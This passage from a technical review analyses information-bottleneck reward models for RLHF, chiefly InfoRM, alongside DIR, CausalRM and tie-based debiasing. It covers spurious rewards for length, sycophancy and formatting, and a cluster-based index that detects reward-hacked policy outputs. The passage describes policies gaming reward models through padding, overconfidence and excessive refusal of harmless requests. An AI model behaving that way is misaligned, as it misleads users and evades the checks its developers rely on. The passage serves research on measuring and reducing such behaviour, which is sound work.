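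| Test set | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful (familiar) | 73.6 → 73.7 | 73.4 → 73.6 | 73.7 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 74.4 |
| Harmless (familiar) | 72.3 → 72.7 | 70.3 → 72.8 | 73.6 → 73.4 | 73.6 → 73.2 |
| RewardBench | 64.9 → 68.7 | 68.9 → 71.2 | 70.0 → 72.1 | 77.3 → 78.5 |
| RM-Bench | 62.1 → 63.3 | 61.1 → 61.5 | 61.8 → 62.2 | 65.6 → 66.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.6 → 46.9 | 44.0 → 45.3 | 47.9 → 50.4 | 53.9 → 54.5 |
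| HelpSteer | 57.6 → 60.2 | 59.8 → 62.7 | 60.3 → 61.1 | 59.7 → 62.3 |

The bottleneck changed accuracy on familiar data by less than half a point in seven of the eight cases. InfoRM was more accurate on unfamiliar data in all sixteen cases, by an average of 2.0 points. We would expect this pattern if ordinary reward models rely on shortcuts that work only on data from the training source.

InfoRM's gain on RewardBench shrinks as the ordinary model gets better, from 3.8 points on Llama2-7B to 1.2 on Qwen2.5-7B. Its smallest average gain, 0.7 points, is on RM-Bench, which was designed to test reward models on subtle differences and on style. If the bottleneck worked mainly by removing stylistic features, RM-Bench should have shown one of the largest gains.

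The individual figures are also uncertain because they have no error bars. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the gain on Qwen2.5-7B is about five questions, compared with 51 on Llama2-7B. The Llama2-7B results on TruthfulQA and the two Anthropic sets are the same as in the 2024 paper, so they are not a second confirmation. The earlier paper also tested AlpacaEval, where accuracy rose from 65.4% to 66.6%.

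A more important gap is the lack of a control with the same architecture but no penalty (β = 0). InfoRM differs from an ordinary reward model in its 128-number vector, extra network and noise, as well as its penalty. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments with agents, such a control showed that the architecture alone made results worse. Without that control, InfoRM's consistent gains on unfamiliar data are good evidence that the whole method helps, but weaker evidence that the penalty produced the gains.

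### Other reward models that limit their representation

*VRM* (2026) is mathematically close to InfoRM. Its encoder infers how much each of several objectives should count from the prompt, and a Gaussian vector of semantic features from the prompt and response together. The model combines these weights and features into a score. One KL term keeps the feature vector close to a standard Gaussian, as in InfoRM, and another keeps the objective weights close to a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for proportions that add up to one.

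VRM's derivation follows the variational autoencoder, whose bound gives the KL terms a weight (β) of 1. That weight would be far too high for an InfoRM-style model that learns from a single binary preference label, because a Z that carries no information about the input is optimal at β = 1. Anyone adapting VRM's loss to plain comparisons therefore needs to check the weight first.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) limits the representation through sparsity, allowing only a few factors to be active for any one response. A second sparsity constraint, on factors shared across the whole dataset, is meant to reduce the influence of biases that recur throughout it. Sparsity limits how many factors the score can use, whereas a KL penalty limits how precisely the encoder can record all of them. A sparse model could still use one of its few active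 factors for length, and the paper describes its explanation of why this would not happen as intuitive.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* instead divides the representation into two parts. One should hold the factors that determine the true reward, and the other should hold factors that should not affect the score, such as length and style. InfoRM has no second part, so its representation can retain a spurious feature that predicts the labels and takes little information to encode.

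A developer who already knows which features are a problem can penalise them directly. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li et al., 2026) presents DIR, a method inspired by the bottleneck that targets chosen biases, including those with a non-linear relationship to the score. Li and colleagues tested it on length, sycophancy and format, and report that it reduced each bias and improved results after RLHF. As with the methods aimed at length discussed earlier, a policy may exploit a related feature that nobody listed.

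In robotics, learned rewards raise the same problem, but a compact representation often serves another purpose. *PrefO2O* (2026) aims to discard what is specific to one task so that preferences transfer to others. It learns from people's comparisons of robot movements on several tasks. Its encoder represents the difference between two movements in a space shared by all the tasks, and this space provides a starting point for the reward on a new task. InfoRM instead encodes each response separately, which lets it score a single answer during reinforcement learning.

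Other robotics work puts the bottleneck in the policy. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds one to policies that learn by imitating demonstrations and reports consistent improvements on two collections of manipulation tasks, CortexBench and LIBERO. But the success rate of the robot policy described earlier fell under a VIB penalty, so the benefit evidently depends on the design.

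The nearest precedent for InfoRM outside language is from 2018, when Peng and colleagues added a bottleneck to discriminators that supplied the reward for a simulated humanoid and judged generated pictures. These discriminators needed no human comparisons, and their labels were always correct. Preference labels are much noisier, so an information budget or penalty weight that suited the discriminators could easily leave a reward model with a Z that carries no information about its input.

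## What the reward model keeps and what it discards

A bottleneck discards information that does not help predict the label. Spurious features such as length, flattery and layout do help predict it, so the training objective favors keeping them. Developers hope the bottleneck will remove these features because people did not mean to reward them, but the objective defines relevance only by what predicts the label, regardless of why it does.

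### Quality and length in one score

Suppose every answer has a quality Q and a length L. The two are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. A labeller's rating is

Y = 0.6 Q + 0.5 L + noise

The noise has variance 0.39, so Y has variance 1. Quality explains 0.36 of that variance and length explains 0.25, which makes the squared correlation 0.61. Because Y is a single number, the Gaussian solution given earlier keeps one direction of the input, the best linear predictor of Y:

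Z = a (0.6 Q + 0.5 L) / √0.61 + ξ

Here ξ is noise with variance 1, and β affects only the gain a. Length therefore supplies 0.25/0.61, or 41%, of the signal at every β below 0.61. When β is 0.61 or higher, Z is pure noise.

| β | Kept about X (nats) | Variance of Z from quality | From length | From noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 21% | 15% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 1.32 | 55% | 38% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 2.52 | 59% | 41% | under 1% |

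Raising β makes Z less informative about length, but also less informative about quality in the same proportion. At every weight, a standard deviation of length raises the signal five-sixths as much as a standard deviation of quality, so a policy will pad its answers if that is easier than improving them.

More data would not help, because nothing in the answers or the ratings marks one of the two properties as the intended one.

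### What the penalty does remove

The penalty removes any information in Z beyond the mixture that predicts the label, such as a topic independent of the rating. Without the penalty, Z can keep such features, and the decoder may respond to them oddly on new inputs.

The penalty also discourages keeping detail about individual training examples. Recording which of 10,000 comparisons an input came from takes 9.2 nats. At β = 0.1 that adds 0.92 to the loss, more than the 0.69 nats by which perfect prediction of a two-way label could reduce it. But an encoder that memorises the labels needs only one bit, as the section on generalisation showed, so the penalty does little to discourage that. A feature that correlates with the training labels by chance also survives, for the same reason that length does.

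### Binary labels and several targets

Preference labels are not Gaussian, but a similar result holds for them. In the equations that Tishby and colleagues derived in 1999, the best encoder satisfies

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−KL(p(y|x)‖p(y|z)) / β)

The encoding depends on the input x only through p(y|x). For a two-way label, p(y|x) amounts to one number, the probability that a labeller prefers the first response. Two comparisons with an 80% probability get the same encoding, even if the preference comes from better content in one and extra length in the other.

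Binary labels allow the bottleneck to merge inputs with similar probabilities. In the earlier example of readers with a slight preference for bullet points, a β of 0.1 was enough to remove formatting this way because quality had only two values, far apart. When quality varies continuously, there is no such gap, and merging inputs with similar probabilities groups good short answers with worse long ones.

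Several targets change more. Suppose a second labeller dislikes length as much as the first likes it:

Y₂ = 0.6 Q − 0.5 L + noise

The sum of the two ratings now depends only on quality and their difference only on length, so quality and length become separate directions. The squared correlation with the ratings is 0.65 for quality and 0.56 for length. At β = 0.6, Z keeps quality and drops length, though it holds only 0.10 nats. When β is below 0.56, Z keeps length as well. If the second labeller is merely indifferent to length, the strongest direction still mixes the two, but length supplies 26% of the signal instead of 41%.

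Disagreement between labellers thus helps separate the two properties, but a dataset with one pooled label per comparison doesn't record it. If every labeller likes length to the same degree, additional ratings don't help separate the two properties.

### Shorter answers from policies trained on InfoRM

Miao and colleagues' main evidence that InfoRM filters out irrelevant information is the length of the answers. They trained one policy on InfoRM and another on an ordinary reward model, then plotted the average length of each policy's answers to a dozen sets of prompts during training. The InfoRM policy's answers were significantly shorter. They think detail is relevant to human preference and "the mere length is not". They also describe the InfoRM policy refusing fewer harmless requests.

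This result is about policies, and it could arise even if Z lost no information about length. In the Gaussian example, compression shrinks the differences between scores as well as blurring them. Smaller reward differences act like a heavier policy KL penalty and keep the policy closer to its starting point. If reinforcement learning lengthens answers, a policy that moves less will also lengthen them less. Comparing the two policies at the same KL from the reference model would help separate these explanations. Training a small classifier to predict length from Z would be a more direct test.

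Another group's measurements suggest that InfoRM's scores can still vary with length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, which introduces the two-part reward model CausalRM, groups preferred solutions to mathematics problems by length and reports each model's average score within each group. The averages for CausalRM had a standard deviation of only 0.03, while those for the comparison models, including InfoRM, fluctuated substantially and tended to fall for longer solutions. Some of that pattern may reflect difficulty, since harder problems often need longer solutions, but one would not expect it if the scores were independent of length.

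### DIR: a penalty on a named bias

Li and colleagues object to InfoRM on the grounds that general compression places no explicit constraint on any particular bias and so cannot guarantee to remove one. The quality–length example supports them. Their method, DIR (Debiasing via Information optimization for Reward models), replaces the charge for all information about the input with a charge for information about a chosen attribute b:

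maximise I(prediction; input) − λ I(prediction; b)

The input is the prompt with both responses, and the prediction is which response the reward model scores higher. The first term leads to the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Li and colleagues apply the data processing inequality to the second term. The prediction depends on the responses only through the language model's last hidden states, so it cannot carry more information about b than those states do.

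An attribute such as exact length is hard to predict from a hidden state, so they use a yes-or-no version: whether the preferred response is the longer one. In each training step:

1. The language model computes a hidden state for each response, and the program subtracts the rejected response's state from the preferred one's to get Δh.
2. A small two-layer classifier q learns to predict b from Δh.
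3. The program compares how well q predicts each pair's own attribute with how well the same outputs would fit attributes taken from other pairs in the batch.
4. The reward model's update reduces the preference loss plus λ times that difference.

For a batch of B pairs, the difference is

penalty = (1/B) Σᵢ [ log q(bᵢ|Δhᵢ) − (1/B) Σⱼ log q(bⱼ|Δhᵢ) ]

If q gives the right answer 90% probability on every pair and the two answers are equally common, the first term averages −0.11 and the second −1.20, so the penalty is 1.10 nats. If q always assigns each answer 50%, the penalty is zero. The expression is an upper bound on the information only when q is close to the true distribution, so the program keeps retraining q. A zero penalty shows that this classifier could not predict the answer, but a stronger one might.

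Li and colleagues print the loss with a minus sign in front of the penalty. Minimising that version would make the hidden states more informative about length, so an implementation needs the sign used here.

DIR needs no noise in the representation. A yes-or-no attribute has at most 0.69 nats of entropy, so the information about it stays finite even in a deterministic network. In the quality–length example, a perfect penalty with a large λ would leave only quality.

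The penalty does more harm when length and quality are correlated. If their correlation is 0.5, the part of quality that is independent of length is Q − 0.5 L, which has a quarter less variance than Q. A score built on it falls when an answer gets longer at the same quality, so removing all trace of length can turn a reward for padding into a reward for brevity.

### How much DIR removed

For the length test, Li and colleagues trained reward models on a public set of about 80,000 comparisons in which the preferred responses were, on average, shorter than the rejected ones. An ordinary reward model nevertheless gave longer responses higher scores on RM-Bench, with a correlation of 0.533 between length and score. DIR lowered the correlation to 0.468, the lowest of the methods compared. Length accounted for 28% of the variance in the ordinary model's scores and 22% with DIR.

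That is a modest change for a method that explicitly targets length. It is also hard to interpret, because a correlation over a whole benchmark mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Only differences between answers to the same prompt affect which answer a policy learns to give. The pooled figure can therefore be misleading. When *Reward Bias Substitution* retested an earlier length correction on five reward models, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four strongest models all ended up with negative correlations, three of them larger in size than before the correction.

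Li and colleagues then trained policies against several reward models and averaged their results on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already had preference training, and a Llama 3 8B model with only supervised fine-tuning. The third column leaves out TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

| Reward used in training | Llama 3.1, average | Llama 3.1, without TriviaQA | Llama 3, average |
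|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.8 | 66.6 | 55.7 |
| Skywork, a public reward model | 63.3 | 65.1 | 56.9 |
| Fixed penalty per token | 61.4 | 63.1 | 56.5 |
| InfoRM | 62.8 | 66.8 | 55.3 |
| DIR | 66.2 | 67.5 | 59.3 |

DIR scored highest on both models. On Llama 3.1, though, most of its 3.4-point lead over InfoRM comes from TriviaQA, where DIR scored 55.9% and InfoRM 30.6%. Without TriviaQA, the lead is 0.7 points. The starting model scored 32.6% on TriviaQA and Skywork 49.0%, so the gap there reflects a failure of the InfoRM policy more than an effect of length. The Llama 3 result is better evidence for DIR because the lead is about the same with or without TriviaQA.

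On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the DIR policy's answers were also shorter than the starting model's, averaging 679 tokens instead of 754, and a language-model judge preferred them 54.3% of the time. On a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, DIR won 19.7% of its comparisons with GPT-4, while InfoRM won 11.0%.

### Sycophancy, formatting and two biases at once

To test sycophancy, Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to one response in each of 20%, 40% or 80% of the training pairs. The preferred response got the phrase in 30%, 50% or 70% of those pairs. They then measured accuracy on clean test pairs and on pairs where the rejected response began with the phrase.

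InfoRM did well here without knowing about the phrase. Across nine training conditions and three accuracy figures for each, it beat the ordinary model in 25 of 27 cases and tied in the other two. It beat DIR in six. With 80% of pairs altered and the phrase favouring the preferred response 70% of the time, accuracy changed as follows:

| Reward model | Clean pairs | Phrase on the rejected response | Drop |
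|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.4% | 79.7% | 6.7 |
| InfoRM | 86.4% | 84.0% | 2.4 |
| DIR | 87.2% | 86.2% | 1.0 |

The theory of the best Z does not predict InfoRM's advantage in this condition, because the phrase helped to predict the labels. Something about training must have contributed. The penalty may slow the learning of weak features enough that the model never fully learns them in a short run. That would be useful in practice, but the advantage might not hold in a longer run or with a stronger bias.

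In the formatting test, a small share of the training data was enough to teach a bias. About 0.7% of the training pairs contained the same response with and without bold type, with the bold version marked as preferred, and another 1.4% did the same for lists. After training, the ordinary model favoured bold 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. Such pairs teach formatting very efficiently because only the formatting can explain the label. DIR brought the rates down to 51.2% and 52.0%. Accuracy improved in three of four RewardBench categories and fell from 98.3% to 93.0% in the fourth.

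Developers can penalise several attributes by adding a classifier for each, but the penalties interfered with each other. With 40% of pairs altered, penalising length alone cut the correlation between length and score from 0.481 to 0.424, but adding a sycophancy penalty raised it to 0.445. When the rejected response had the phrase, accuracy was 88.6% with the sycophancy penalty alone and 84.4% with both penalties, slightly above the ordinary model's 82.6%.

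λ needs as much care as β. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on the hardest part of RM-Bench from 47.9% to 64.4% but reduced it on the easy part from 88.9% to 74.9%, and accuracy on RewardBench dropped sharply. Li and colleagues call this over-correction and recommend λ = 1.

### Splitting the representation in two

DIR requires each bias to be named and measured. CausalRM is meant to avoid this requirement by dividing its representation into the two parts described earlier. A linear layer computes the reward from only the "causal" part. A decoder has to reconstruct the language model's hidden state from both the causal and "non-causal" parts, so information removed from one has to go into the other. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the preference from the non-causal part, and the encoder is trained against it to keep preference-related information out of that part.

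The labels define both the causal and the non-causal part. If length predicts the label, the adversary can use it, so training pushes length out of the non-causal part. Reconstruction then favours putting it in the causal part, where the reward layer can use it. Nothing in the loss identifies what caused a labeller's choice, despite the names of the two parts.

The experimental results were better than this suggests. The researchers put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of preferred training responses and 20% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time, so the phrase predicted preference in those pairs better than most reward models do. When the phrase was added at random to familiar test data, accuracy was lower than after clean training by 11.4 points for the ordinary model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM.

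A perfect label predictor would have relied on it heavily, as with Li and colleagues' phrase. The experiment therefore supports CausalRM as a training method but does not answer the theoretical objection. InfoRM's robustness to the phrase did not extend to mathematics, where the accuracy of policies trained on InfoRM fell from 66.9% before reinforcement learning to 48.0% after it.

### Adding information about what people meant

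Other methods supply evidence that ordinary preference labels lack. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* when such evidence is enough. They consider two situations, and in both they assume that hidden variables, some of them spurious, generate each text.

In the first case, a developer has a measured stand-in for the bias, such as response length. If changes in the stand-in affect the spurious variables strongly enough, a model that fits the data can recover everything independent of the stand-in, up to a reversible transformation. In the quality–length example, measuring length would be enough to recover quality. But the method treats any variable that depends on the stand-in as spurious, so it would also discard useful detail that tends to make answers longer.

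In the second, several labellers each respond to a different set of variables, and there is no stand-in. Under assumptions that include linear rewards, the variables they all respond to can be recovered. If one labeller responds to quality and length and another to quality alone, the shared variable is quality. An ordinary bottleneck trained on both ratings would still draw 26% of its strongest signal from length.

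The guarantee fails if all the labellers share a bias, which Ng and colleagues say would be indistinguishable from a genuine factor. The Gaussian example had the same limit. The guarantee also requires every labeller to care about every genuine factor, because a variable that one labeller ignores drops out of the shared set.

The experiments cover only the first situation and use small models, with BERT as the encoder and GPT-2 as the decoder. On artificial data, the recovered variables and the true ones predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83. In a test with planted sycophancy, accuracy in the worst condition was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores.

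Labelled ties are a more direct way to add the missing information. A tie is a pair of responses with the same substance and a different surface, such as a plain answer and a padded version of it. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, include each tie in both orders, so that neither response wins more often. For a score difference m, the average loss on a tie is

−½ [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ]

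The loss is lowest, at 0.69 nats, when the two scores are equal, and a difference of 2.2 raises it to 1.2. The analysis concerns direct preference optimization, where the difference m comes from the policy's own probabilities, but a reward model could use the same loss on its scores.

The quality–length example shows roughly how many ties are needed. Suppose the model is trained with squared error on as many ties as ratings, and the items in each tie differ only in length, by a typical amount. The weight on length then halves from 0.5 to 0.25, and length's share of the signal drops from 41% to 15%. Nine ties for every rating would reduce the weight to 0.05.

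That could be expensive, so Moya and colleagues study which ties to choose. The model learns nothing from a tie whose responses already have equal scores. Under simplifying assumptions, someone who can see only the scores should choose the ties with the largest score differences. In their experiments, selected ties reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger random set did. The developer still has to know how to change a response's surface without changing its substance, and the model doesn't learn to ignore flattery from ties that vary length.

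### Biases that move or persist

*Reward Bias Substitution* shows the shift from one bias to another using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, trained by reinforcement learning with and without a per-token penalty. The figures are averages over four runs per setting.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
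| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. The policy also became more confident and much less accurate on open questions, while its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the change. A likely explanation is that the policy learned to drop hedges, which lengthen answers and tend to lower reward model scores.

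This experiment penalised length in the reward instead of using a bottleneck, so it doesn't show that InfoRM or DIR has the same side effect, but it does show why a lower length correlation is not enough to establish success. The paper proves a stronger point with four hypothetical starting policies. All four share the same reward model, correction and test set, so their test scores are identical. After training, one policy improves cleanly, another improves but drifts towards a second bias, a third swaps one bias for another, and the fourth gets worse through over-correction. Even knowing the true quality of every answer in the test set would not help predict which outcome each policy would have.

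The paper surveys 30 published remedies, and none has enough reported evidence to certify that it removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Twelve have better results from a trained policy but no measurements of the other biases.

Strong reward models still have the familiar biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five such models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 ranking. For each problem in a set of school mathematics questions, they produced a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a padded correct answer nearly three times as long. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to avoid a preference for length, favoured short answers instead and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

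All five also preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, and hedging a correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length, hedging and answer position by deleting a single direction from the model's hidden state. This method did not work well on sycophancy or on a preference for the style of particular language models.

### Testing what a reward model has kept

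A reward model can be accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons and still depend on length, so a more informative test starts with a written list of properties to check. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The list should also include a property the model should keep, such as correctness, because a Z that contains no information would pass every test for bias.

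1. **Probe the representation.** Train a small classifier to predict each property from Z on responses the reward model has not seen, and test it on different prompts. Do this for the sampled Z, for its mean and for the language model's hidden state before the bottleneck. If a property splits the responses evenly and the classifier's loss on new data is 0.50 nats, Z holds at least 0.19 nats about it. Repeat the test among correct answers only, because a classifier may otherwise infer length from quality. In the Gaussian example at β = 0.1, a linear probe would recover 38% of the variance in length and 55% of the variance in quality.

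2. **Score matched pairs.** Take answers with the same substance and change one property, for example by padding them or by adding an opening that agrees with the user. Record the average difference in score and the average squared difference, which Moya and colleagues use as a measure of spurious reliance. The squared figure catches a model that rewards length on some prompts and punishes it on others, where the plain average could be zero. Raw differences mean little alone, so compare them with the typical gap between a correct and an incorrect answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.5 turns an even choice into a 62% preference.

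3. **Measure accuracy with one property held fixed.** Fein and colleagues' three-answer design works well. The model should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded. A higher figure for padded answers indicates a preference for length, and a lower one indicates over-correction. With existing comparisons, a developer can compute accuracy separately for pairs where the better response is longer, shorter or about the same length.

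4. **Remove the property and score again.** Average the hidden states of padded answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to length 1 to get a direction p. Then replace each hidden state h with h − (p·h)p and recompute the scores. If the gap between matched pairs shrinks and accuracy holds up, the score was using that direction. If nothing changes, the model may encode the property in a more complicated way.

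5. **Repeat the tests on answers chosen for their scores.** Sample many answers to each prompt, keep the one with the highest score, and measure its length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. Use at least two starting policies from different model families, because the same reward model can succeed with one and fail with another.

The first two tests can disagree, and the combination helps to locate the problem:

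| Probe finds the property | Matched pairs differ in score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Z holds the property and the score uses it |
| Yes | No | Z holds the property, but the decoder ignores it on these inputs |
| No | Yes | The probe is too weak, or the pairs differ in something else |
| No | No | No sign of the property on these inputs |

The second row still calls for caution, because a policy may produce inputs to which the decoder does respond. Running the same tests on an ordinary reward model and on the bottleneck architecture, with β = 0 and with several larger values of β, shows which changes come from the penalty. If the model loses information about length and correctness together as β rises, it is behaving like the Gaussian example, and a larger β will not separate them.

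## Training a policy against the compressed reward model

Miao and colleagues mainly test InfoRM by checking whether policies trained on it improve by a standard other than InfoRM's own score. In simulation, a larger reward model stands in for people, and the researchers can track its score throughout training. With real human comparisons, they have no such score, so they use GPT-4 to compare the finished answers.

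### A simulation with a known true reward

In the 2024 simulation, the "gold" model that stands in for the human is based on Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters. The policy is a Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models being tested have 70 million, 410 million or 1.4 billion. All the training data come from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions for this kind of research.

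1. The researchers fine-tune the policy on 10,000 demonstrations and train the gold model on 20,000 comparisons.
2. The policy writes two answers to each of those 20,000 instructions, and the gold model picks the better one.
3. In one version of the resulting dataset, the researchers flip 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among labellers.
4. They train each reward model on these comparisons and then train the policy against it on 20,000 further instructions. The algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual choice for RLHF.

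With a standard reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, the gold score fell late in training while the reward model's own score kept climbing. Flipped labels made the decline worse. Miao and colleagues found that both scores kept rising with InfoRM, whether or not the data contained flipped labels. Larger versions of InfoRM did better, but adding the bottleneck helped more than enlarging a standard model. InfoRM still performed well when the policy trained on instructions from Flan, a different collection, whereas the standard model did much worse.

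They also added a KL penalty on the policy when training against the standard model, and varied the penalty's weight. With flipped labels, raising the weight up to 0.001 helped, but raising it further lowered the final gold score. InfoRM beat the standard model at every weight they tried.

The simulation mainly tests resistance to noise. Random flips turn a 90% preference into a 70% one and leave an even choice even, so they never change which answer labellers prefer on average. They make overfitting more likely without favouring length or flattery. The gold model is also a learned reward model, and if it rewards length, a policy can raise its gold score by padding its answers. The simulation therefore can't detect a spurious feature that both the gold model and the model under test reward.

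### Real comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge

In the second set of experiments, Vicuna-7B was both the starting policy and the base of the reward models, which were trained on Anthropic's public comparisons. A separate experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers once in each order, because judges tend to favour the answer in one position.

The opponents included two ways of combining several reward models. An ensemble averages their scores and marks an answer down when they disagree. WARM averages their weights to make a single model. Against the standard reward model on helpfulness prompts, InfoRM won 54.5% of the comparisons, tied 33.5% and lost 12.0%, a lead of 42.5 percentage points. The table gives InfoRM's lead, meaning wins minus losses, over each opponent:

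| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.0 | 40.5 | 28.7 | 63.6 |
| Standard reward model | 42.5 | 40.9 | 21.6 | 58.8 |
| Standard with KL penalty | 29.5 | 32.9 | 12.2 | 58.8 |
| Ensemble | 19.3 | 33.4 | 12.4 | 50.9 |
| WARM | 15.6 | 37.1 | 1.1 | 44.8 |

InfoRM won more often than it lost in every comparison, although it nearly tied with WARM on AlpacaFarm. Miao and colleagues tried three learning rates for the standard model and for WARM, and five KL weights. The dialogue results in the table use the settings that gave InfoRM the fewest wins. The methods also combine well, and a version of InfoRM with averaged weights beat WARM 47.6% to 17.2% on helpfulness prompts.

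The standard model without a KL penalty is a weak baseline, though, because its policy may have trained past its best point. In an experiment in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, stopping a standard run when a measure of unusual answers (explained below) rose improved its results substantially and put it ahead of the run with a KL penalty. Some of InfoRM's lead over the standard model might therefore disappear if both runs stopped at their best checkpoints.

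GPT-4-1106-preview both judged the AlpacaFarm answers and decided which answers showed reward hacking. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the win rates from its judgments depend on how the prompt is structured.

### InfoRM without a KL penalty against a standard model with one

The 2024 results suggest that a bottleneck does better than the policy KL penalty, a familiar method that takes little compute and limits how far a policy moves from its starting point. With the penalty added to the standard model, InfoRM still led by 29.5 points on helpfulness prompts and 32.9 on harmlessness prompts, down from 42.5 and 40.9 without it.

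The 2025 experiments cover four language models, and their results are less favourable. This table shows InfoRM's wins, ties and losses against a standard reward model with a KL penalty. PKU-SafeRLHF, like Anthropic's harmlessness set, consists of prompts that invite unsafe answers.

| Language model | Anthropic helpfulness | AlpacaFarm | Anthropic harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
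| Llama2-7B | 64.4 / 25.7 / 9.9 | 45.2 / 34.9 / 19.9 | 34.9 / 36.7 / 28.4 | 39.6 / 35.8 / 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 / 20.4 / 9.1 | 61.5 / 25.1 / 13.4 | 37.6 / 29.5 / 32.9 | 39.6 / 28.4 / 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 / 23.2 / 14.7 | 44.8 / 35.7 / 19.5 | 29.7 / 32.5 / 37.8 | 31.5 / 33.0 / 35.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 / 24.8 / 12.1 | 56.4 / 33.0 / 10.6 | 25.1 / 47.6 / 27.3 | 24.0 / 48.9 / 27.1 |

InfoRM won easily on both helpfulness sets with every model. It lost more often than it won in four of the eight harmlessness tests, all four with Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3-8B. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* nevertheless claims in its captions that InfoRM and its extension "consistently deliver superior RLHF performance", but acknowledges in the text that InfoRM still shows some reward hacking on harmlessness prompts.

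These losses are small. If each test used 500 prompts, the lead would have a standard error of three to four points, so the Llama3-8B results would count as ties and only Qwen2.5-7B's 8-point deficit on Anthropic's prompts would stand out. But InfoRM's average lead is only 2 points on the eight harmlessness tests, compared with 45 on the helpfulness tests.

The mix of training prompts may explain why the 2024 result looked better. The main 2025 experiments use equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts during reinforcement learning. A secondary experiment uses twice as many helpfulness prompts, which the researchers describe as a setting with a low risk of hacking. Its results for InfoRM match the 2024 figures to within 0.2 points. In that setting, InfoRM leads the KL-penalised model by 33 points on harmlessness prompts, compared with 6.5 points on Llama2-7B with the equal mix.

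A policy trained on harmlessness prompts can learn that refusing is safe and then refuse too much. This is consistent with GPT-4's judgments during training, in which the InfoRM policies' win rates fell somewhat toward the end of training on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts but not on the helpfulness sets. A KL penalty would slow such a decline whatever its cause.

### Hacked answers as outliers

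Miao and colleagues noticed that answers that looked like reward hacking had unusual encodings in InfoRM. They had GPT-4 label such answers using three criteria: severe repetition, refusal of a harmless request, and straying far from the question. They then plotted the encodings of answers from the starting and trained policies. In both papers, most of the answers labelled as reward hacking lay away from the starting policy's cluster. The 2025 version shows the same pattern for four language models on fifteen datasets.

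Outliers in a standard reward model's hidden states did not reliably match the labels. The researchers conclude that the pattern depends on the bottleneck and that their monitoring methods work only with InfoRM. A developer can still use InfoRM to monitor a policy trained against another reward model, as the researchers did for many of their examples.

The labels cover only some kinds of reward hacking, and the three criteria don't include false statements, flattery or unjustified confidence. A fluent wrong answer that scores well would be labeled normal, so the plots cannot show whether such answers are encoded unusually. Repetition, refusals and off-topic text are also easy to notice by reading a few dozen answers, while a monitor is most useful for problems that are harder to see.

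### The Cluster Separation Index

The 2024 measure, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI), compares a trained policy's answers with the starting policy's:

1. Generate answers to a fixed set of prompts with both policies and encode them with InfoRM.
2. Group the trained policy's encodings with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.
3. Average the encodings in each cluster to get its centre.
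4. Measure the ordinary straight-line distance dᵢ from each centre to the nearest answer from the starting policy.
5. Multiply each distance by nᵢ, the number of answers in the cluster, and add up the results:

CSI = Σ nᵢ dᵢ

Suppose 950 answers form a cluster whose centre is 0.2 from the nearest starting answer, and another 50 form a cluster whose centre is 6 away. The first cluster contributes 190 and the second 300, so the small, distant cluster accounts for most of the total of 490. Because the index is a sum, doubling the number of prompts would roughly double it, so a developer should keep the prompts fixed during a run.

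When Miao and colleagues trained a policy on a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, as a group of outliers appeared in the plots. The index stayed much lower when they used InfoRM.

Their early-stopping rule looks for such a jump. At each evaluation t, the program computes the change in the index and divides it by the average of all earlier changes:

Δₜ = |CSIₜ − CSIₜ₋₁|

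ratio = Δₜ / average(Δ₁, …, Δₜ₋₁)

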